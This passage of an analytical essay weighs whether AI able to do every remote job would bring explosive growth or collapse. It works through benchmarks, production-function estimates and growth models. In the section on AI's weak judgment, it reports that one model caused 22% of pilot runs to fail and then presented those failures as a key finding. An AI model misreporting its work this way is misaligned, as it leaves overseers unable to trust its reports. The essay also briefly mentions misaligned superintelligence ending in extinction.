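# Would AI that can do any remote job lead by default to explosive growth or collapse, and could regulation prevent it?

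## The claim and what it depends on

Much paid work, including nearly all programming, translation, accounting and design, needs only a computer and an internet connection, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to the world economy if AI could do all remote work. Some expect a boost like those from electricity and computers, while others expect growth many times faster than any on record, or a catastrophe that ends economic life.

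Some writers hold that a mild outcome, with neither explosive growth nor collapse, is unlikely, and that governments could secure it only by holding the technology back. Two terms help state their claim precisely. A *remote task* is work that someone can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. *Remote-capable AI* is AI that matches competent people on every remote task, though not necessarily on physical work. The claim has three parts.

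- (a) If remote-capable AI exists, the default outcome is either explosive growth or collapse.
- (b) Only strict regulation would produce a moderate path instead.
- (c) Regulation that strict may not last.

Explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate. Collapse means a lasting, drastic loss of output, population or human control over society. The default outcome is what would probably happen if no one made an unusual effort to prevent it. A moderate path means that growth continues at single-digit rates, without collapse, after AI can do any remote job. Strict regulation means binding limits on building or using advanced AI, tight enough to keep capability or output well below what is possible.

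The claim is about what follows if AI that can do any remote job exists. People can accept or reject the claim whether they expect such AI in 2028 or in 2060.

(a) is easier to satisfy than it looks in that neither outcome has to be probable on its own. A forecaster who gave explosive growth without collapse a 35% chance and collapse a 25% chance would still have to accept (a), because the two add up to 60%. But (a) is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because the definitions leave a gap between moderate and explosive growth. Growth of 15% a year, for example, would double world output in five years but count as neither. Anyone who says that there is no middle has to rule out growth in that gap too.

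(b) does not follow from (a) either. Customers who refused to deal with machines, or firms that voluntarily held back their best models, might slow things down without any law. If (a) is false because growth would be moderate anyway, (b) is false too.

### Two futures and no middle

Michael Dickens (2026) clearly stated the view behind (a) in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*: "Only two futures are plausible." In one, AI progress slows because it hits a natural wall or civilisation decides to stop. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the world "radically weird", with self-replicating space probes, digital minds and molecular nanotechnology.

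The post addresses animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AI to make lab-grown meat cheap while today's bans on it stay in force. Dickens thinks this is incoherent, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, would replace human labour and judgment in every field, including lobbying and lawmaking. AIs that think at a hundred times human speed might make 500 years of technical progress in about five years. It could take longer because some work has to happen in sequence, or less time because the AIs would also be smarter. Even if AI stopped at the level of a very able human, Dickens expects unemployment close to 100%.

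Growth and collapse both belong to Dickens's weird future, which ends in extinction if the superintelligence is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The deliberate stop belongs to the other, ordinary future. Dickens comes close to (b) here, arguing that once capable AI exists and no natural limit holds it back, only restraint can keep the world ordinary.

Commenters on the post identified its weak point. One, titotal, objected that Dickens had simply assumed that AI would soon deliver every technology anyone has ever proposed. Practical and logistical limits are hard to see in advance. A person in 1965 would have struggled to imagine a future in which powerful computers fit in a pocket but no astronaut had gone beyond the moon. Another commenter, Hazo, pointed to limits on demand, since many people want their food to seem natural and may still want that however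 advanced the alternatives become.

Dickens replied that it is reasonable to leave AI out of one's plans because it is too unpredictable, but unreasonable to predict that it will transform technology without changing regulation. That is a fair criticism of the campaigners, but it does not justify the two-futures statement, because if nobody can predict which obstacles will limit AI's effects, they cannot all be ruled out.

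Dickens's AI also differs from remote-capable AI in that it builds probes and nanomachines, while remote-capable AI works through a screen and would need robots to do physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that 0.3% will take 40 years to reach 10%. On those figures, remote-capable AI could exist for decades before full automation, the point at which AI and robots do every task that people do. Believers in explosive growth can answer that past price trends came from human engineers, and remote-capable AI would supply vast amounts of engineering labour. So (a) depends partly on whether that labour could speed up mines, factories and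 field trials as well as design work.

### Growth rates and the long-run record

Forecasts in this debate often give a multiple by which output will grow, as in Matthew Barnett's estimate of what automating all remote work would add. If output grows to *M* times its starting level over *T* years, the average yearly growth rate is *M*^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Rise in output | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
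|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 15% a year | 7% a year | 3.5% a year |
| Tenfold | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |

Whether a given gain is explosive therefore depends on how long it takes to spread through the economy. A tenfold rise over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, amounts to just under the threshold of 30% a year. Over twenty years, it amounts to about 16% a year. Such a rise may also be a level effect, a one-off move to a higher level after which growth returns to its old rate. Sustained growth of 30%, by contrast, doubles output in a little over two and a half years and raises it almost fourteenfold in a decade.

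History offers evidence both for and against explosive growth. Before about 1700, growth in output per person was near zero, and a projection from that record would have missed the industrial world completely, so growth rates can change by a large factor. But the US growth rate has been steady since 1870. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025) puts it at about 1.9% a year per person, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. At that rate income per person doubles every 37 years, and it rose about eighteenfold between 1870 and 2024. At 30% a year, the same rise would take eleven years.

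Those inventions each took over some tasks and left people to do the rest. AI that can do any remote job would by definition leave no remote task that people do better, so the flat stretch, which covers 150 years of partial automation, may be weak evidence about what such AI would do.

Wynne and Derr's article is famous for a chart that extends the American record to 2050 along four lines. The first continues at the historical rate. The second adds 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. The third represents a benign "singularity", in which machines surpass human intelligence, learn to produce everything and end scarcity. The fourth represents a singularity that ends in human extinction. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the benign singularity line as rising almost vertically and the extinction line as falling to zero.

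In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey rightly complained that neither extreme line rests on a model or even a spreadsheet. Wynne and Derr themselves call both lines hypothetical and see little evidence for giving either much weight. Their preferred line should be read just as carefully. An extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth for ten years leaves income about 3% higher than it would have been, which Moneywise estimates at roughly $2,900 per American in 2050. The 0.3 is the bottom of a range from Goldman Sachs economists that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Even the top of that range would mean growth of about 5% a year per person, which is still moderate.

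But none of these figures is conditional on AI being able to do every remote task. The chart isn't evidence for or against (a), because it shows what two economists thought likely in 2025, including their doubts about whether such AI will arrive, and because someone drew the line that rises to infinity by hand.

### How near remote-capable AI is

No AI system yet matches people on every remote task. The most direct measure of the gap is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable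 client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

By mid-2026 the best score had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes this comparison from Anthropic's launch figures. The best score has risen sixteenfold in little more than a year. It cannot keep rising at that pace because it cannot exceed 100%, but agents that once failed almost every project now complete about two in five.

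These numbers depend on using human evaluators. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed 6.25%. For instance, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and operating professional software is among the things current agents do worst.

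Even a score of 100% on this test would not show that an AI is remote-capable. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI can automate whole professions.

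The same caution applies to the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person needs. On METR's original chart, the leading models' horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The horizons' growth rate is better established than their length. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed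 for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and they too are self-contained. METR's guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire with little or no context. The time-horizon measure doesn't work on the broader mix of work in the Remote Labor Index, because agents there do no worse on projects that took people longer. The models that the Center for AI Safety tested still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they take only minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

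AI models lag most in judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The research institute Epoch AI found the same weakness when it gave models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models satisfied 65% of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard.

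Somebody has to check and repair work that meets only 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI has so far affected the economy less than expected from its test scores. They dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If other tasks follow the same pattern, the economic effect of each will stay small until AI's output no longer needs repair, and then grow quickly.

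## An estimate of what automating all remote work would do

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, made the most direct estimate of what would happen if AI took over every remote task while people kept all other work. He concluded that US output would at least double, and more likely rise more than tenfold. The difference between those figures depends mostly on how easily remote work can replace in-person work (the elasticity of substitution), which nobody has measured directly.

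### How much work is remote

Barnett began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. GPT-4o labelled 34% of the tasks as remote. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that people could do a similar share of US jobs, 37%, entirely from home, but that figure counts whole jobs rather than tasks. Barnett found that only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote.

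Dingel and Neiman were more generous because they ruled out only jobs with features that clearly prevent working from home, such as daily work outdoors. They call the 37% an upper bound. The figure includes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers, many of whom were teaching by video at the time, and would be about five percentage points lower without them.

Barnett's labels also imply that most remote tasks belong to jobs that mix remote and in-person work. If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, the 13% that look fully remote account for well under half of remote tasks. People like nurses, who write up notes but also lift patients, do the rest. AI that wrote the notes would free part of a nurse's day, but hospitals would still need the nurse to lift patients.

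Barnett then assumed that AI would multiply remote labour by a factor of 100 to 1,000. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 34% of the workforce is about 54 million people, and multiplying that gives 5 to 54 billion digital workers. Barnett estimated that ten billion of them would need the equivalent of 250 million Nvidia H100 chips running at full efficiency, which he thought achievable in the early 2030s. He also assumed that half of the people AI displaced would move to in-person work.

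### The production function and its ceiling

To get from labour to output, Barnett used a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote labour and N is in-person labour. A is the level of technology, which multiplies everything else. The weight α is the initial importance of remote work, and Barnett set it at 0.34. The parameter ρ determines how easily one kind of labour replaces the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work, firms raise the ratio of remote to in-person work by σ%.

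When an input gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if σ is above 1, because firms buy so much more of it, and falls if σ is below 1. Barnett gives an example of each case. Powered looms made cloth cheap, and textiles grew into a major part of the British economy. Machines also made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, and agriculture has shrunk to 1–2% of US output.

To see what this means for AI, set A, R and N all to 1, so that output also starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

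Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As remote labour grows, the term 0.34/R shrinks towards zero and output approaches N/0.66, or about 1.5. Even unlimited remote labour cannot raise output above that, because in-person labour limits it. Output has a ceiling at every σ below 1, equal to N × [1/(1 − α)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling, because the contribution of remote labour keeps growing.

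The following table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with α at 0.34 and in-person labour fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Remote labour × 100 | Remote labour × 1,000 | Unlimited remote labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 4 | 26 | 241 | no ceiling |
| 10 | 31 | 303 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity (σ) of 0.9, the ceiling on output is 42 times today's level. That is too high to matter, because even a thousandfold increase in remote labour raises output only sixfold. For that increase to raise output tenfold, the elasticity would have to be about 1 or more.

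Displaced workers who move to in-person jobs raise all of these figures. If half of the 34% who work remotely move, in-person labour grows from 66% of the workforce to 83%, an increase of 26%. At σ = 0.5, that lifts the ceiling from 1.5 to 1.9, which is the doubling in Barnett's pessimistic case. If all of them moved, the ceiling would be 2.3. Even if remote and in-person work could not replace each other at all (σ = 0), output would rise by 26% if half moved.

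The ceiling also depends on α. With both inputs starting at 1, α is the share of income that goes to remote work, but Barnett's 34% is a share of tasks. Remote jobs pay better than average. Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs can be done from home and that these jobs earn 46% of all wages. With α at 0.46, the ceiling rises from 1.5 to 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and from 5.3 to almost 12 at σ = 0.8, even if no one moves. Barnett's estimate is therefore too low on this point for the United States. But part (a) of the claim is about world output, and for the world his estimate may be too high, because Dingel and Neiman also found that poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs. With α at 0.25, the two ceilings are 1.3 and 3.2.

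The bottom row of the table, where σ is 10, is Barnett's optimistic case. Output is 300 times today's, but in-person labour has not changed, so people have about as many builders, cooks and nurses as before. Remote work accounts for 99.6% of output. The figure therefore makes sense only if people would value the extra software, films, designs and advice at hundreds of times everything the economy now produces. Barnett's preferred forecast, a rise of more than tenfold, is far below what his formula gives for a thousandfold increase in remote labour at that elasticity.

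### The evidence for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, about a third of US workers began working from home. US output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and Barnett attributes much of that fall to the millions of people who stopped working altogether. If remote and in-person work were strong complements, he reasons, such a large shift to remote work should have reduced output far more. When he fitted his formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9. He warns against relying on that number, because the model is not robust and the data cover only one country, but he thinks the data show that σ is well above 1.

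The problem is that the pandemic mostly changed where people worked, and much less what they did. An accountant who took her laptop home in March 2020 went on doing accounts. Her tasks already counted as remote before the pandemic, because she could have done them from home. For the purposes of automation, R and N hardly changed. The pandemic tested whether people can do the same task as well at home as in the office. The Kenan Institute (2021), a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, uses "substitutability" in this sense, giving the example of a video call that replaces a meeting. *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2021) puts the elasticity between working at home and working at the office at about 5. The version published in 2024 models home working as a complement to office work. Neither result shows whether more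 remote work, such as accounting, can make up for a shortage of non-remote work, such as bricklaying.

The people who went home were those whose work was easiest to do remotely, so their experience is a poor guide to the tasks that were still done in person. Government stimulus also supported output at the time. Official statistics may have missed a fall in quality too, as Barnett acknowledges for doctors who saw patients by video.

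Barnett replies to part of this. He argues that output may have held up because far more tasks are remote than anyone had thought, and not because remote tasks easily replace in-person ones. AI would then have more work to take over, so the effect would be enormous either way. This supports the doubling but not the tenfold rise. If remote tasks make up 60% of all work, σ is 0.5 and no workers move, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its current level. For a tenfold rise with the same σ, remote tasks would have to make up 90% of the economy.

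Barnett's other evidence is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, which economists have studied for decades. He thinks it is a fair stand-in because remote work is mental rather than physical. His value of about 4 matches the estimate in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), which pools published estimates and corrects them for bias. The paper gives a lower bound of 2, which would mean there is no ceiling.

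But the same four economists had earlier put the US figure below 1, at 0.6 to 0.9, in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021). They worked from a similar body of estimates both times. In 2021 they judged that researchers had made the elasticity look too high by leaving out statistically weak results, and in 2024 that selective publication had made it look too low. In Barnett's formula, the 2021 figure implies a ceiling and the 2024 figure doesn't. Because the answer crossed 1 when they changed their statistical method, it can't settle whether there is a ceiling.

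The number may also be the wrong one to use, because a worker's education doesn't reliably show whether their job can be done remotely. Surgeons and schoolteachers are highly educated but do most of their work in person, and many call-centre workers need no degree but could work from anywhere.

The AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) use the same kind of formula to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* divides the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers what people can do "virtually, remotely, purely through information processing", as they put it in Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. They set the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors at 0.6, so output levels off however fast AI improves. With Barnett's α, that elasticity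 limits output to 1.9 times its current level, or 2.3 times once half of the displaced workers have moved into physical work.

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no direct measurement exists. They took 0.6 from studies of how easily machines replace workers in US manufacturing, reasoning that machines resemble the physical input and workers the intelligent one. This is no firmer than Barnett's analogy with skilled and unskilled labour. Their examples are more persuasive. A better controller can reduce waste in a car factory, but the cars still need steel and rubber. Better teaching materials still need a teacher to use them, and pupils in US school districts that taught online during the pandemic did markedly worse. They also note that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, even though computing power was doubling about every two years.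 This evidence is weaker because computers in the 1990s could not do whole jobs.

### Why a high elasticity might not last

Even a correct elasticity for today's economy might mislead, because it describes small changes and Barnett applies it to a thousandfold change. A published reply to his article illustrates this with an imaginary economy with only two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Customers switch easily between the two products, but each industry needs remote and in-person labour in almost fixed proportions. When remote labour becomes cheap, accounting gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. The economy as a whole then behaves as if remote work could easily replace in-person work, with an elasticity of about 10. But as accounting expands, its own need for in-person labour starts to limit its growth, the elasticity drops below 1, and output levels off.

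The rise in output depends on how much in-person labour the accountants need. If it makes up 1% of their inputs, a thousandfold increase in remote labour raises total output about fiftyfold, compared with three hundredfold under Barnett's formula. If it makes up 25%, output can't exceed 2.3 times its starting level, because that is the most the economy could support even if all the bricklayers retrained to do the accountants' in-person work. Yet the elasticity measured at the start would be near 10 in both cases.

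This is a strong objection to Barnett's higher figures. Real economies have hundreds of industries, and even the most digital of them need electricians and buildings. Barnett could answer that some digital products, such as games, need almost no in-person labour for each extra copy. That is true, but the economy could grow three hundredfold through such products only if people wanted hundreds of times as much of them.

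The reply also questions Barnett's pessimistic case. He took σ = 0.5 from the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods, reasoning that nothing replaces food for someone who is starving. But the economists he cites were modelling inflation policy in developing countries, and seem to have chosen the value as a plausible guess. Estimates of how easily US industries replace one purchased input with another are often much closer to zero. At σ = 0.3, unlimited remote labour would raise output by 20%, or by 50% if half of the displaced workers moved to other jobs, so output might not double.

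None of these arguments establishes a value for the elasticity σ, but they suggest it is likely to fall as remote labour becomes abundant, because the things people spend most on, such as housing, food, transport and medical care, require someone or something to handle physical objects. As long as only people can do the in-person work, a two- to fivefold rise is easier to defend than a rise of tenfold or more.

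### From remote work to physical work

When σ is below 1 and remote labour is plentiful, output is proportional to in-person labour, N. Output then grows at the same rate as in-person labour, be it 3% a year or an explosive 30%. Whether remote-capable AI leads to explosive growth therefore depends on how fast it can increase the supply of physical work.

AI could do this without robots by directing human workers. A former accountant wearing a camera and an earpiece could wire a house under the instructions of an AI electrician. Such guidance would help more displaced workers move into physical jobs and make people in those jobs more productive. If σ is 0.5 and every displaced worker takes up in-person work, output rises to 2.3 times its old level. If AI guidance also doubles what each in-person worker gets done, output reaches 4.6 times its old level. For output to rise tenfold, each would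 have to become more than four times as productive. That is hard to imagine in jobs like nursing or roofing, where even a worker who always knows the best next step is limited by how fast they can work by hand. AI might also invent better tools and materials, which would raise A, the level of technology that Barnett holds fixed.

Robots could raise the ceiling much further. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder points out that jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have also handled radioactive material with remotely operated machines since the late 1940s, and have used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

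Operating a robot over an internet connection is itself a remote task, which strengthens the last part of this argument. By definition, remote-capable AI could do it as well as a competent person. Remote operators can already do some skilled physical work with existing equipment, but people have mostly used such equipment where no one could safely go. This is partly because a remote operator costs as much as a worker on site, and partly because the machines are often slower and clumsier than human hands. A cheap AI operator would remove only the first of these obstacles.

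Binder thinks price will not be an obstacle. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, but Binder assumes a robot that can do the whole job and is built in the volumes of the car industry. Such a robot would pay for itself in under a year even if it worked at half the speed of a person for only 40 hours a week. The main uncertainty is whether engineers, human or artificial, can soon build machines dexterous and reliable enough for most physical jobs. AI that can do any remote job would supply as many engineers as the available chips could run, but they would have to test their designs on physical prototypes.

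The number of robots needed is large but plausible. A robot that works day and night at human speed does about as much as four people on 40-hour weeks, so ten million robots would add the labour of about 40 million people, more than a third of the in-person work Americans do now. Binder estimates that yearly production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. He expects investors to bid up the price of machine tools and construction work in the meantime, and factory employment may rise during the boom.

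Even so, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, with electricity generation doubling in about four. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, which is far above anything in US peacetime history but below the explosive threshold. His headline figure, a doubling every year, applies to an economy that has already automated all physical production. He also thinks a few unautomated tasks would do little to limit growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But if AI did only remote tasks, people would still be doing 66% of the tasks, and the workers freed from the rest could expand in-person labour by only about half.

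### How fast the gain could arrive

Without robots, automating remote work produces a one-time rise in output, so whether growth is explosive depends on how quickly that rise happens. The 1.9-fold rise at σ = 0.5 would amount to explosive growth of 30% a year only if it took about two and a half years. Over a decade, it would average less than 7% a year. Growth would also be explosive if output rose fivefold in about six years or tenfold in less than nine.

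In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue that growth could rise steeply. They describe GATE, Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI and automation reinforce each other. In its default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, slightly less than Barnett's estimate of the share that can be done remotely. This happens even though the model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks.

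A burst like that could happen even if output has a ceiling. If AI does 30% of tasks at that elasticity and every displaced worker moves to other work, output can rise at most about 2.5-fold under Barnett's formula. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in five years. In GATE, growth continues past that point because AI goes on to automate more tasks. But the model leaves out robotics, which AI would need for many of those tasks.

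Potlogea and Ho don't take GATE's timing literally. In the default run, growth is 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and the recommended investment in AI is $25 trillion in 2025 alone. Growth at the point where AI could do 40% of tasks fell to 12% a year when they assumed that AI companies would capture only part of the value they create, that investors would doubt how far automation can go, and that displaced workers would not move to other tasks.

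The need to build hardware and move workers into new jobs limits how fast this could happen. Ten billion digital workers need hundreds of millions of chips and the power stations to run them, and people still have to build both. For half of the displaced workers to move, some 27 million Americans would have to take up in-person work, many in trades they have never practised. If that move took ten years, remote-capable AI would push growth above 30% a year only if the elasticity were about 1 or higher, or if robots could take over much of the physical work within the same decade.

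## What growth models predict if AI replaces all labour

Once robots can do physical work too, in-person labour no longer limits output. Most standard growth models then predict explosive growth, because a fully automated economy can build workers just as it builds machines. This prediction requires robots as well as AI, so it does not apply while people still do most physical tasks, even if AI can do every remote one.

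### Workers that can be built

Economists usually trace output to labour, technology and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). An economy can save part of its output to build more capital, but it can't expand its workforce this way. If the workforce stays the same size, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because the same workers have more machines to run. Saving alone therefore can't sustain growth, which in the long run has to come from a larger population or better technology.

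For most of history, though, higher output did lead to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. But from about 1880, people in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer. This broke the loop, and output per person there has kept growing at about 2% a year. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

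This explanation is more useful than extending the historical curve. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple equation to estimates of output since 10,000 BC, and it predicts infinite output by 2047, which is impossible. The loop could still speed up growth for a time before something else limited it. The evidence for the loop is weaker than the smooth curve suggests, because estimates of ancient output are rough and some economists think institutions mattered more than population. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers if AI doesn't replace them.

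Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

Here A is productivity and K is everything the economy can build. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, but each further gain takes more effort. Erdil and Besiroglu infer from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort eventually raises US productivity by about 25%, a factor of 2^0.32. Growth then accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must exceed 0.68.

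Today K includes only capital, which earns about a third of income, so the sum is about 0.65 and growth doesn't accelerate. With AI workers and robots in K, β could be as high as 1, because a second copy of every factory and every worker should produce as much as the first. Doubling K and research effort would then raise output 2.5-fold, so the next expansion could be larger.

### What an AI worker costs

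That condition shows whether growth would speed up, but not how fast it would be. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu used a simpler model with no technical progress at all, in which the economy invests a share *s* of its output in AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. This is also roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu think it costs to match a human brain, which they assume performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain actually performed ten times as many, the same formula would give growth of only 6% a year. Full automation could therefore lead to moderate growth if AI workers were expensive.

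The $15,000 figure seems too low, even if Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the brain is right. They assume that a $30,000 Nvidia H100 chip uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of 1.6 brains. That works out to $37,500 per worker, and $15,000 is closer to the cost of a single year of the worker's time. The chips also need replacing after three years, but the formula treats wear as negligible. If the economy has to replace a third of its chips and 5% of its other capital each year, growth of 30% requires a cost of about $7,000 per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost per worker would fall to $7,000 in about six years, or by around 2030, so the correction delays explosive growth but does not rule it out.

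A $30,000 robot that did the work of four people, as in Binder's estimate, would add $7,500 per worker, roughly doubling the $7,000 cost. A few more years of falling prices could offset that increase.

A more basic objection is that AI workers don't buy anything. When the human population doubles, twice as many people want houses and meals. If only AI workers multiply, each person would have to consume far more, and expanding production that way may be harder without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, but point out that the average person could consume many times more without new technology by living as the richest people in their country already do.

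Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens if AI never takes over some tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output by a factor of 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of tasks that people still do. If people still do 66% of tasks, as in Barnett's estimate for remote work, output rises 2.3-fold. If they do only 10%, it rises a hundredfold, and growth would average more than 30% a year if the rise took 17 years or less. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the physical tasks that remote-capable AI would leave to people.

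The hundredfold figure is an upper limit, since AI labour can't be unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. Overall, they judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, allowing for the chance that regulation holds AI back.

### A hundred million AIs, doubling every year

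*Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft essay by Cunningham, an economist formerly at OpenAI, makes the same argument with simple numbers. Cunningham imagines AI that can do every human task, including physical tasks through robots. The economy starts with 100 million such AIs, about one for each H100-equivalent chip likely to exist in 2030, and their number doubles every year. He places them all in the United States and assumes that labour earns two-thirds of income, so output rises in proportion to labour^(2/3) if capital is fixed.

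Cunningham's formula implies that doubling the labour supply each year would raise output by 2^(2/3) − 1, or 59%, each year, although he writes that it would rise by a third. But doubling the number of AIs does not double total labour while people still make up much of the workforce. With 170 million human workers, doubling the number of AIs from 100 million to 200 million raises total labour from 270 million to 370 million in the first year, and output by 23%.

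The growth rate rises as AIs come to outnumber people. The last column of this table also includes capital growth, assuming that capital starts at three times yearly output, the economy invests 20% of output in it, and 5% of it wears out each year.

| Year | AIs at end of year | Growth with fixed capital | Growth with new capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 23% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 million | 33% | 35% |
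| 3 | 800 million | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% | 61% |
| Long run | – | 59% | 100% |

Cunningham is right that output would eventually double every year, because capital would come to grow as fast as labour. He expects this "pretty soon", but growth is still only 61% in the fifth year. He also expects faster research to add to growth. If research effort doubled every year, Bloom's estimate implies that productivity growth would take some years to reach 25% a year.

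World output would rise more slowly at first. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so adding 100 million AIs would raise world output by only about 2% in the first year. World growth would pass 30% in the sixth year if each AI did the work of one average worker, and sooner if each matched an American worker, who produces several times the world average.

The thought experiment assumes the doubling, which Cunningham bases on trends in chip production, but his AIs also need robots to do physical work. If robots multiplied more slowly than chips, most of the new AIs could do only remote tasks, and the limits on Barnett's estimate would apply again. Cost would be a smaller obstacle. At $7,000 each, the 1.6 billion AIs added in the fifth year would cost about $11 trillion, or some 6% of US output by then.

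### Growth at the pace of computing power

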